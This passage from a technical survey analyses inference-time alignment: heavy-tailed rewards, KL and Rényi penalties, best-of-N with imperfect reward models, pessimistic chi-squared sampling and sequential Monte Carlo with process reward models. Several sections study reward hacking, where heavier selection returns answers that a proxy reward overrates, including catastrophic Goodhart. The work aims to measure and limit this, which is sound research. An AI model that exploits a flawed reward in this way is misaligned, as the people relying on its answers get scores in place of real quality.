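A pool of N answers still has finite weights, but drawing more answers makes the collapse worse. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. At β = 1, the average gap between the two largest log-weights is about 4.5 in a pool of 1,000 answers and about 45 in a pool of 1,000,000. For Gaussian rewards, this gap slowly shrinks as N grows.

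A language model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) acknowledges this and calls a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to sufficiently large values. For such a reward, the target distribution exists, but it may put almost all its probability on texts that nobody will ever sample.

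### Why a KL penalty fails under a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues studied whether a KL penalty protects against errors in a reward model. They proved that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

The policy makes extreme rewards slightly more common. With the 1/x³ tail, a reward above 10,000 has probability 10^−12. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average reward by 15 and the penalty by only 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by 15, but adds only 0.0003 nats to the penalty. The penalty stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows much more slowly than the rewards.

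We can write the reward as r = V + X, where V is the answer's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, policies of this kind gain enormous rewards while the average of V stays near its original level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They thought training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence.

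Light tails help if the error is independent of usefulness. The weight then factors as

exp(r/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β)

so V follows its own tilted distribution, whatever the error does. If V has no upper limit and Z is finite at every β, its average grows without limit as β falls to zero. The error still makes sampling more expensive, because M is the product of the values for V and X. With Gaussian error as widely spread as V, the required exponent doubles.

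Even when tails are light, the error X must be independent of the usefulness V. In one counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian, and X is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The reward model is unbiased at every V, yet the average usefulness of answers with r above a threshold tends to zero as the threshold rises, because the highest rewards come from error on mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone could not explain why training on imperfect rewards had worked.

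### Weights that grow more slowly than an exponential

If exponential weights give an infinite Z, a different penalty can define a target that exists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the limit on KL divergence with a limit on the Rényi divergence of order q > 1:

D_q(π ‖ π_ref) = ln E_ref[(π/π_ref)^q]/(q − 1)

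At q = 2 this is ln(1 + χ²), so a cap of ε nats also caps M at exp(ε). The best policy under the cap weights each answer by (r − t)₊^{1/(q−1)}, where the threshold t depends on the cap. At q = 2, the weight is zero below t and rises linearly above it. Such a policy exists even for a heavy-tailed reward, if the reward has finite variance.

Zhang and colleagues describe tails by a shape τ, where the probability of a reward beyond x decays at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^τ), up to a constant factor. A Gaussian has τ = 2, an exponential has τ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average reward for every τ > 0. Their bound on the gain from best-of-N is of order (ln N)^{1/τ}. With τ = ½, the best of a thousand draws is typically near 48 times K, and the best of a million is near 191 times K.

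One of their examples, adapted to decoding, shows that limiting the KL divergence from the reference model does not always limit the average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. The decoder returns the best of N answers with probability c/ln N and an ordinary sample from the reference model otherwise. Its KL divergence from the reference model is never more than c nats, but for a reward with an exact Weibull tail of shape τ below 1, its average reward grows without limit as (ln N)^{1/τ−1}.

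Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on scores from a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the judge. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the original model. Under Rényi penalties with orders from 2 to 10, the scores usually rose and levelled off. They found the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, and in an experiment where the policy learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

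Penalty strength confounds the comparison. Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient at 1 for every order, and for a given policy the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The higher-order runs therefore had penalties at least as strong as those in the lower-order runs, which might explain some of their stability.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose the form of the weight separately for each prompt. For rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their weight is

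w = [1 + (q − 1)·r/β]^{1/(q−1)}

which approaches exp(r/β) as q approaches 1 and equals 1 + r/β at q = 2. The linear version is much cheaper to sample. At β = 0.05, its weights range only from 1 to 21, so M is at most 5.8 for any reward distribution. The price is a much milder target, in which an answer with the top reward gains at most a factor of 21 over one with reward zero.

The method estimates a tail parameter κ = 1/α from the top √N rewards and moves q from 1 towards 2 as κ increases. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" for a large κ, which means that many answers score close to the maximum. This kind of tail makes sampling easier and is nearly the opposite of a heavy-tailed unbounded reward.

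Their theoretical argument for the rule weakens at strong tilts. It depends on approximations to √M, the factor that multiplies the reward model's error in their bound. At κ = 10 and β = 0.05, their approximation gives √M = 11, but the exact value is 1.15. At κ = 0.1, where they describe the distortion as mild, the approximation gives 3, but the exact value is 53. The approximations omit terms that dominate when β is small, and including them reverses which of the two settings has the larger √M.

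The experiments are better evidence for the method. Hsu and colleagues tested three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models on test sets that included GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. They generated 4,096 responses per prompt and drew pools of up to 1,024 from them. As the pools grew, accuracy under hard and soft best-of-N eventually fell even though the reward kept rising. The linear rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the late decline.

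### The tails of real reward models

Reward models have mostly shown light upper tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model and found a roughly Gaussian distribution with a longer tail on the low side. On random token strings, the results were ambiguous for Starling and roughly Gaussian for a smaller model. They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, far from the extreme rewards at small KL divergence that their theorem describes.

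Later measurements look similar. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and sampled 5,000 completions of each from a small Llama model. The main body of the Skywork-Reward-V2 score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports negative skewness, from −0.75 to −0.22, for four prompts with 8,192 scored responses each.

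A mix of good and bad answers can complicate the tail of the reward distribution. *BEACON* (2025) reports that a Nemotron reward model's scores were roughly normal within correct answers and within incorrect answers, with different means and variances. Yano and colleagues show that in such a mixture, the highest scores eventually come from the group with the larger variance, even if its mean is lower.

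Hsu and colleagues found that κ varied widely across 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing alignment methods. They used the median, 0.1, as their reference value. This corresponds to a tail exponent of 10, so M would eventually grow as the tenth power of the tilt. The estimate of κ depends on the maximum they assumed when scaling the rewards, because κ describes how scores concentrate near that maximum.

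None of these samples contains scores high enough to show how many draws a strong tilt needs. The largest of 5,000 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, but at a = 6 the tilted target is centred six standard deviations above it. If the Gaussian tail continues that far, M is about 4 × 10^15. If the tail ends at four standard deviations, M is about 5,200. About 85% of pools of 5,000 draws from the full Gaussian would contain no score above four standard deviations, so they could not be used to distinguish the two cases.

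## Best-of-N when the reward is only a proxy

Hard best-of-N, the limit of soft best-of-N as β falls to zero, always returns the highest-scoring of its N answers, so N is its only setting. The score usually comes from a learned reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want, such as a correct proof or a helpful reply. If the score measured exactly what people want, the sampler would only have to find high-scoring answers. With a proxy, the sampler can reach its target and still return bad answers, and drawing more answers can make the results worse.

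### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

Many papers took the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model to be exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N, about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward. As N increases, best-of-N soon returns the higher-reward output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

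The formula is nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a reference probability above δ and no two answers tie, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 1,000, the gap is below 0.1 nats if δ is at most 5 × 10^−8, and many long answers are less likely than that. Ties also lower the divergence. With a pass/fail reward and a pass rate of one in a hundred, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a pass, and its divergence is 4.6 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to rewards with ties and gave conditions for equality.

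Mroueh also proved that the Gaussian limit on reward gains, σ√(2·KL), applies to any reward whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For best-of-1,000, this limit is 3.44σ, and the actual gain for a Gaussian reward is 3.24σ. Doubling the limit requires four times the KL divergence, so best-of-N would need about 50 billion answers.

This limit applies to the score used for selection. Mroueh describes earlier experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared a proxy reward with the "gold" reward it was trained to predict. The proxy reward grew roughly as √KL under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but the gold reward eventually fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

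### How more samples can make answers worse

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are correct, and the reward model scores each of them 0.6. Another 0.1% are wrong but overrated, with a score of 1, and the remaining 79.9% are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the N samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

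| N | Pools with an overrated answer | Average score of the returned answer | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.12 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.54 | 88.4% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 0.61 | 97.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.64 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.85 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1.00 | 0.7% |

Best-of-N fails with few draws because many pools contain no correct answer, and with many draws because the reward overrates some wrong answers. As β goes to zero, the tilted target puts all its probability on these overrated answers. Best-of-5,000 samples this target almost perfectly, so it is nearly always wrong. Best-of-24 works so well because 97.6% of its pools contain no overrated answer.

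A small N limits the damage from errors in the reward because no rule for selecting among N samples can make an answer more than N times as probable as it was under the reference model. The same limit applies to good answers, so a small N also makes the search for them less effective.

Sriraman and Block, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy, with a separate term for each of the two failures. The first term is the divergence E_M that appears in the floor on selection rules, with M slightly smaller than N. It measures how much of the better policy best-of-N can't reach, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term grows as N times the rate at which the reward model misjudges pairs of ordinary answers.

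### Coverage and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same trade-off for average reward. They distinguish the true reward r* from the reward model r̂, and measure the quality of r̂ by its mean squared error on answers from the reference model:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

The performance standard is a comparator π*, any policy with a high average true reward. A sampler's regret is the comparator's average true reward minus its own. Two quantities describe how well the reference model covers the comparator:

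C = E_{π*}[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]

C_∞ = max_y π*(y)/π_ref(y)

The average coverage C is 1 + χ², with the comparator as the target, and C_∞ is the largest ratio of the comparator's density to the reference model's. A large value of either means poor coverage. If the comparator is the reference model restricted to correct answers, and these have total probability p under the reference model, both equal 1/p. But the two can differ greatly. For a Gaussian reward tilted at a = 1, C is 2.7 and C_∞ is infinite.

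For any selection algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, Huang and colleagues construct a case with regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computation cannot lower it, because a reward model with a small average error can still be very wrong on the answers that matter. If its root-mean-square error is 0.1 and all of the error falls on 1% of reference answers, it can be wrong by a full point on each of them.

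For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, their guarantee is, up to constant factors,

regret ≲ C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term falls as the pool becomes more likely to contain answers as good as the comparator's. The second term is the loss from errors in the reward. It comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a policy's average reward error by ε times the square root of that policy's 1 + χ². For best-of-N, 1 + χ² is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, by Mroueh's bounds.

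At the best N, the guarantee shrinks as ε^{2/3}, while the lower limit for all algorithms shrinks faster, as ε. At ε = 0.001 these rates are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues show that a better analysis cannot close this gap, because in some problems where C is nearly constant, best-of-N cannot do better than ε^{2/3} at any N.

Best-of-N does better if C_∞ is also small. The first term then becomes exp(−N/C_∞), and N only needs to be a modest multiple of C_∞. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore close to optimal for pass/fail tasks, where C and C_∞ are equal.

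### A penalty that limits the damage at any N

To separate the search for good answers from protection against reward errors, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. "Pessimism" is a term from reinforcement learning for distrusting high estimates where there is little data to support them. The algorithm's target maximizes

E_π[r̂(y)] − (γ/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where γ is the strength of the penalty (β in their notation). The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by

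w(y) = (r̂(y) − λ)₊/γ

where the threshold λ makes the average weight 1. This is the same linear weight above a threshold that Zhang and colleagues obtained from a cap on Rényi divergence of order 2.

The algorithm draws N answers and solves for the λ that makes their average weight 1. It then applies rejection sampling to N new draws, using the largest possible weight, M = (r_max − λ)/γ, as the bound. If it rejects them all, it returns one extra draw. For rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most 1 + 1/γ, so the number of draws needed grows as 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors. Rejection sampling from an exponential tilt can require exp(1/β) draws.

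In the example with overrated answers, γ = 0.1 gives λ = 0.104. Correct answers then have weight 4.96, overrated answers 8.96 and other wrong answers zero, so the target is correct 99.1% of the time. The sampler accepts about one draw in nine. An exponential tilt with β = 0.1 gives an overrated answer 55 times the weight of a correct one, so its target is correct only 78% of the time. The best choice of β, about 0.14, raises this to 88%. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the exponential tilt can miss the optimal guarantee at every β.

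Raising N does not change the algorithm's target. It makes the estimate of λ more accurate and reduces the chance that the sampler rejects every draw. The regret guarantee,

regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + γ·C + ε²/γ

therefore holds for every sufficiently large N. With γ = ε/√C, it matches the lower limit up to a constant. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but they acknowledge in a footnote that performance can still decline with N if it was initially better than the guarantee. What they prove is that it never falls below the guaranteed level.

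Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They point out that reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of a reward may mean little. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the mean squared error but not which answer best-of-N selects. They therefore measure the win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats an ordinary reference answer. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than a simpler rule.

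That rule returns a random answer from the top 1/M of the pool, where M stays fixed as N grows. It never increases an answer's probability by much more than a factor of M. In the example with M = 10, about 1% of the answers in the top tenth are overrated and 99% are correct, however many answers the sampler draws. But someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where a decline at large N is not a concern.

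### Experiments on mathematics and exam questions

Huang and colleagues tested four small language models on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. The four reward models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. For the Phi-3-Mini language model, the table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the model alone, with the chi-squared method first and best-of-8,192 second.

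| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared method has the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about five or six points on MMLU. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best γ but left N at 8,192. The clearest result is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than a single draw. Every task was graded as right or wrong, and in theory a well-chosen N is nearly optimal under such grading. Huang and colleagues expect larger differences under finer grading, such as checking a whole proof.

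In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found a similar decline at much smaller N. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and raised N from 1 to 512. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it penalizes all departures from the reference model alike, including improvements. Their alternative trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the prediction error alone gave 22.1% at N = 512, compared with 11.0% when it was combined with the reward. In their example of a highly rated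 wrong answer, the response also ignored the required format. Some of the benefit may therefore come from selecting answers in a familiar format. If so, the method would help less with errors in well-formatted answers.

### Finding the best N or temperature

If some true rewards are available, it is possible to look for the best N directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert each proxy score to its percentile u among reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When no scores tie, the percentile of the answer that best-of-N returns has density N·u^{N−1}. If r*(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the average true reward under best-of-N stops rising where

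∫₀¹ r*(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^{N−1} du = 0

In the example with overrated answers, the solution is 24.2, so the best whole number is 24. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation, or a corresponding one for soft best-of-N, using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a reward model that takes more compute to run, and the calibration is needed only once.

The average true reward can have several turning points as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, it either changes in one direction or has a single turning point. Suppose the true reward is 1 between percentiles 0.5 and 0.9 and again between 0.999 and 0.999999, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.99 at N = 5,000, before falling towards zero. Their claim holds for best-of-N if the true reward rises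 and then falls as the percentile increases. Otherwise, a search that stops at the first peak may miss a much better N.

They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more answer than that number, and returns the highest-scoring one. Averaging N·u^{N−1} over this random N gives the density

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1))

which is close to an exponential tilt of the percentile. At equal average reward, its KL divergence from the reference model exceeds that of the exact tilt by at most 0.007 nats.

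This result applies only to tilting by percentile. In the example, Best-of-Poisson with μ = 25 returns a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 88% for the target that tilts by raw score. Percentiles preserve the ranking of the overrated answers but discard their large margin over the correct ones. If the reward model is accurate, however, such margins are useful information.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts from an existing dataset with 12,600 answers per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. An established reward model served as the true reward, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies. In the runs where the true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline. Where the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, it was best to ignore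 the proxy and sample from the reference model.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also finds, both in theory and in experiments, that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor. In the example with overrated answers, soft best-of-1,000 with β = 0.14 is correct about 88% of the time, compared with 37% for hard best-of-1,000. But hard best-of-24 is correct 97% of the time and takes far less compute.

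### Combining several imperfect models

Another approach is to use more than one source of evidence. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, first add a second exponent to the tilted target:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α·exp(r(y)/β)

At α = 1 this is the usual target. A larger α favours answers that the reference model already considers likely, which can offset a reward model that overrates unusual ones. They then generalize the formula to several models, each of which gives an answer a score s_i(y), either a log-probability or a reward:

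π(y) ∝ exp(Σ_i ω_i·s_i(y))

This is called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The weights ω_i can be negative and need not add up to one. The sampler draws answers from the reference model, subtracts that model's log-probability from the combined score because the draws already account for it, and then applies soft best-of-N. Strong ω_i therefore cause the same weight collapse as a small β.

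The weights are chosen by gradient ascent to maximize the average true reward on a calibration set with known correct answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, by pairing a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled. They used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, the best weight on it was negative, because its preferences then helped identify wrong answers. Each question had at most five options, so they could sample the target exactly, and the test therefore doesn't measure how many samples are needed.

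The GSM8K experiment combined the average log-probabilities per token of four language models. Each model in turn served as the reference model that generated the candidates. The accuracies below are averages over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

| Reference model | Alone | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score | Best ordinary best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
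| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Ordinary best-of-N gives most of the improvement when the reward is the best single model's score or a simple sum. Calibrated weights add one to three percentage points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Selecting among a weaker model's answers never matched a single answer from Phi-3.5-mini, even though Phi-3.5-mini helped score them.

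Adding models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues show this for yes-or-no questions, treating each model's evidence for the right answer as Gaussian. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, four independent models together are right 97.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, four are right 89.7% of the time, and no number of them can exceed 92.1%.

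### What selection needs from the reference model

The guarantees for best-of-N, the chi-squared method and the top-1/M rule all compare the output with a policy that the reference model covers. They are weak if good answers are extremely rare, because most pools of samples then contain none.

Poor coverage also increases the regret that reward errors can cause. With a root-mean-square error of 0.02, cutting the share of good answers from 1% to 0.1% raises the lower limit on worst-case regret from 0.05 to 0.16. Other selection methods also depend on coverage. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces scores with estimated preferences between pairs of answers, and the bound it proves grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) protects the data used to train the reward model and still matches the limit of Huang and colleagues,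 which depends on coverage.

The cap on amplification requires no assumption about coverage or the reward. If harmful answers have a total probability of one in a million under the reference model, best-of-1,000 returns one with probability at most one in a thousand, even if the reward model prefers them. This can be reassuring when N is small, but best-of-N can still return harmful answers more often than the reference model does, so safety test results for the reference model do not directly apply to best-of-N.

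Testing the reward model on ordinary answers has a similar weakness. In the example with overrated answers, a test of 500 reference answers would include no overrated ones 61% of the time, although best-of-1,000 returns one for most prompts.

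## Resampling partial answers with a process reward model

Best-of-N uses as much computation on an answer that goes wrong in its first line as on one that is heading for a correct result. A particle filter can drop the bad answer and copy the good one while both are still unfinished. Here the particles are partial answers instead of simulated atmospheres, and scores from a process reward model (PRM) replace the observations. Statisticians call the general method sequential Monte Carlo (SMC).

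### Extending, weighting and resampling

Divide an answer into H steps, which may be single tokens or longer blocks of text, and write y_{1:h} for its first h steps. Let V̂(y_{1:h}) be the PRM's score for this partial answer. For a complete answer, the score is the tilt itself, w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). If the target is the reference model conditioned on being correct, w(y) is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. SMC starts with N empty answers and repeats three operations:

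1. Extend each particle by one step drawn from the reference model.
2. Give it the weight V̂(y_{1:h})/V̂(y_{1:h−1}), its new score divided by its old one.
3. Draw N particles from the pool, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

After the last step, SMC returns one of the particles at random.

Dividing by the old score prevents double counting, because earlier rounds of resampling have already favoured particles with high scores. When the weights are multiplied along a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel and leave w(y)/V̂(∅), where ∅ is the empty answer. With enough particles, SMC therefore samples from the tilted target even if the intermediate scores are poor. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the choice of scores affects the variance of the weights but not the target. The one condition is that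 a partial answer may score zero only if all its completions have zero weight.

In the earlier problem, two equally common methods, A and B, lead to a correct answer 90% and 10% of the time. If the PRM's scores are the averages of exp(r/β) at β = 0.2, they are 134 after A, 16 after B and 75 before the choice. Of 1,000 particles, about 500 start with each method. Their weights are 1.79 for A and 0.21 for B, so resampling leaves about 895 particles with A and 105 with B, the proportions in the target. After the second step, a correct answer has weight 1.11 if it used A and 9.4 if it used B, while wrong answers have weights below 0.1, so the second round of resampling removes nearly all of them. The split between methods doesn't change, because the average weight within each group is 1.

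### What a perfect PRM would provide

The scores in this example are the true values

V*(y_{1:h}) = E_ref[w(y) | y_{1:h}]

the average tilt over the reference model's completions. They satisfy a consistency condition, known as a Bellman equation:

V*(y_{1:h}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:h})·V*(y_{1:h}, a)

The value of a partial answer is the average of its values one step later. If the PRM gives these values, the intermediate target at step h, proportional to π_ref(y_{1:h})·V*(y_{1:h}), is exactly the distribution of the first h steps of answers drawn from π_β. The weight of a particle is then the density ratio of its newest step alone:

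V*(y_{1:h}, a)/V*(y_{1:h}) = π_β(a | y_{1:h})/π_ref(a | y_{1:h})

SMC therefore never has to correct for the whole density ratio at once. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* points out that the largest ratio over whole answers of H steps can be 2^H even if no single step has a ratio above 2. Suppose the reference model tosses a fair coin 100 times and the target is the run with 100 heads. Sampling whole runs takes about 2^100, or 10^30, attempts. With a PRM that scores zero after any tail, SMC with ten particles fails only if all ten toss tails at the same step. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 at each step, so SMC reaches 100 heads with a probability of 91%, using 1,000 tosses in all.

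Real PRMs only approximate V*. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) distinguishes PRMs that judge whether a step contains an error from those that estimate the chance of finishing correctly. These estimates come from a limited number of sampled continuations. If a partial solution succeeds 10% of the time, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time, and a label equal to the observed success rate would be zero. For a pass/fail reward with success probability p, the true value is 1 + p(e^{1/β} − 1), so even an accurate p must be converted before use at a given β.

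### From exponential to polynomial cost

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, asked how inaccurate the scores can be before SMC loses its advantage. They measure inaccuracy by how far the scores violate the Bellman equation. The Bellman error is at most ε if every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score one step later. They also assume that no single step changes the score by more than a factor of L. Under these conditions, a total variation error of at most δ requires no more than

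N = L⁶·H·(1 + ε)^{6(H−1)}/(2δ)

particles. With H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 12 million for ε = 0.01 and about 10^29 for ε = 0.1. If ε is proportional to 1/H, the exponential factor stays bounded and N grows only linearly with length.

Zhu and Lu also prove lower bounds for any sampler that can only draw steps from the reference model and query the PRM. In the worst case, the work grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^{2H/3}. If the only limit on the scores is L, it grows at least as fast as L^{2H/3}, which is about 10^20 for L = 2 and H = 100.

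A PRM that is 10% inconsistent at every step may still be useful for long answers, because the lower bound describes the worst case, in which the inconsistencies can compound. If each one inflates the score by 10%, the total error after 100 steps is a factor of about 14,000, but if they fluctuate, every score may stay within a factor of two of the true value, however long the answer is. The distance between V̂ and V* at each step is therefore more informative than the Bellman error alone.

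### The bound of Golowich and colleagues

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, use that distance, and they average it over the target instead of taking the worst case. Their bound on SMC's error depends on two quantities. Action-level coverage, C_act, is the largest density ratio of any single step:

π_β(a | y_{1:h})/π_ref(a | y_{1:h}) ≤ C_act for every partial answer y_{1:h} and next step a

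A small C_act means that the reference model proposes every step the target needs reasonably often.

The other quantity is the chi-squared error of the PRM. At each step h, the PRM defines its own intermediate target, proportional to π_ref·V̂. Let χ²_h be the chi-squared divergence of the correct intermediate target from this one, and let C_χ² be an upper bound on χ²_h at every step. In terms of the scores,

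1 + χ²_h = E_β[V̂/V*]·E_β[V*/V̂]

where E_β averages over the first h steps of target answers. Multiplying every score by the same constant changes nothing. If half the scores are twice the true value and half are half of it, χ²_h is 0.56.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the answer returned by SMC has a total variation distance from the target of at most

√(H²·C_act·(C_χ² + 1)/N)

The proof estimates the normalising constant Z by multiplying the starting score V̂(∅) by the average weight of the pool at each of the H steps. This estimate, Ẑ, may be too high or too low in any single run, but if each run counts in proportion to its Ẑ, the returned answers follow the target exactly, for any number of particles. SMC's error comes from counting all runs equally, so it is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z. Each step adds an error of at most about Z·√(C_act(1 + C_χ²)/N) to Ẑ, and summing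 these errors over H steps gives the factor H.

For H = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the bound requires 4 million particles for an error of 0.1. The stated bound omits a factor of one half that appears in the proof, and restoring it reduces the number to 1 million. Running 4 million particles to answer one question is impractical, but the bound is still useful because it limits how fast the requirement grows. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the required particles by four, whereas with sampling whole answers it can square the number of samples required.

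The guarantee applies to one returned answer, averaged over many runs. The N final particles of a single run may still be nearly identical, because they can all descend from the same early partial answer.

### Errors that do not build up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives two examples that show what a population of particles adds. Both use a simpler sampler that keeps one partial answer and chooses each step with probability proportional to π_ref·V̂. This sampler is exact with a perfect PRM, but small errors in the scores can accumulate over a long answer.

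Suppose the reference model chooses uniformly among the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target forbids *c*. The PRM is correct except that it overrates any partial answer ending in *a* by 10%. The one-particle sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Its total variation error is about 0.55 over 1,000 letters and 0.98 over 10,000. In SMC, a particle that gains the 10% bonus for its latest letter loses it at the next step, when SMC divides the particle's weight by the old score. The PRM's chi-squared error is only 0.002 at every length, and adding particles reduces SMC's error towards zero.

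In the other example, each step is 0 or 1, and the tilt multiplies an answer's weight by e for every 1. The PRM is accurate but one step late, so its score for a partial answer counts every step except the latest. The one-particle sampler gets no guidance when it chooses a step, so its output has the same distribution as the reference model's. SMC can use the late information because resampling at the next step favours particles whose previous step was 1. Here χ²_h is 0.21 at every intermediate step.

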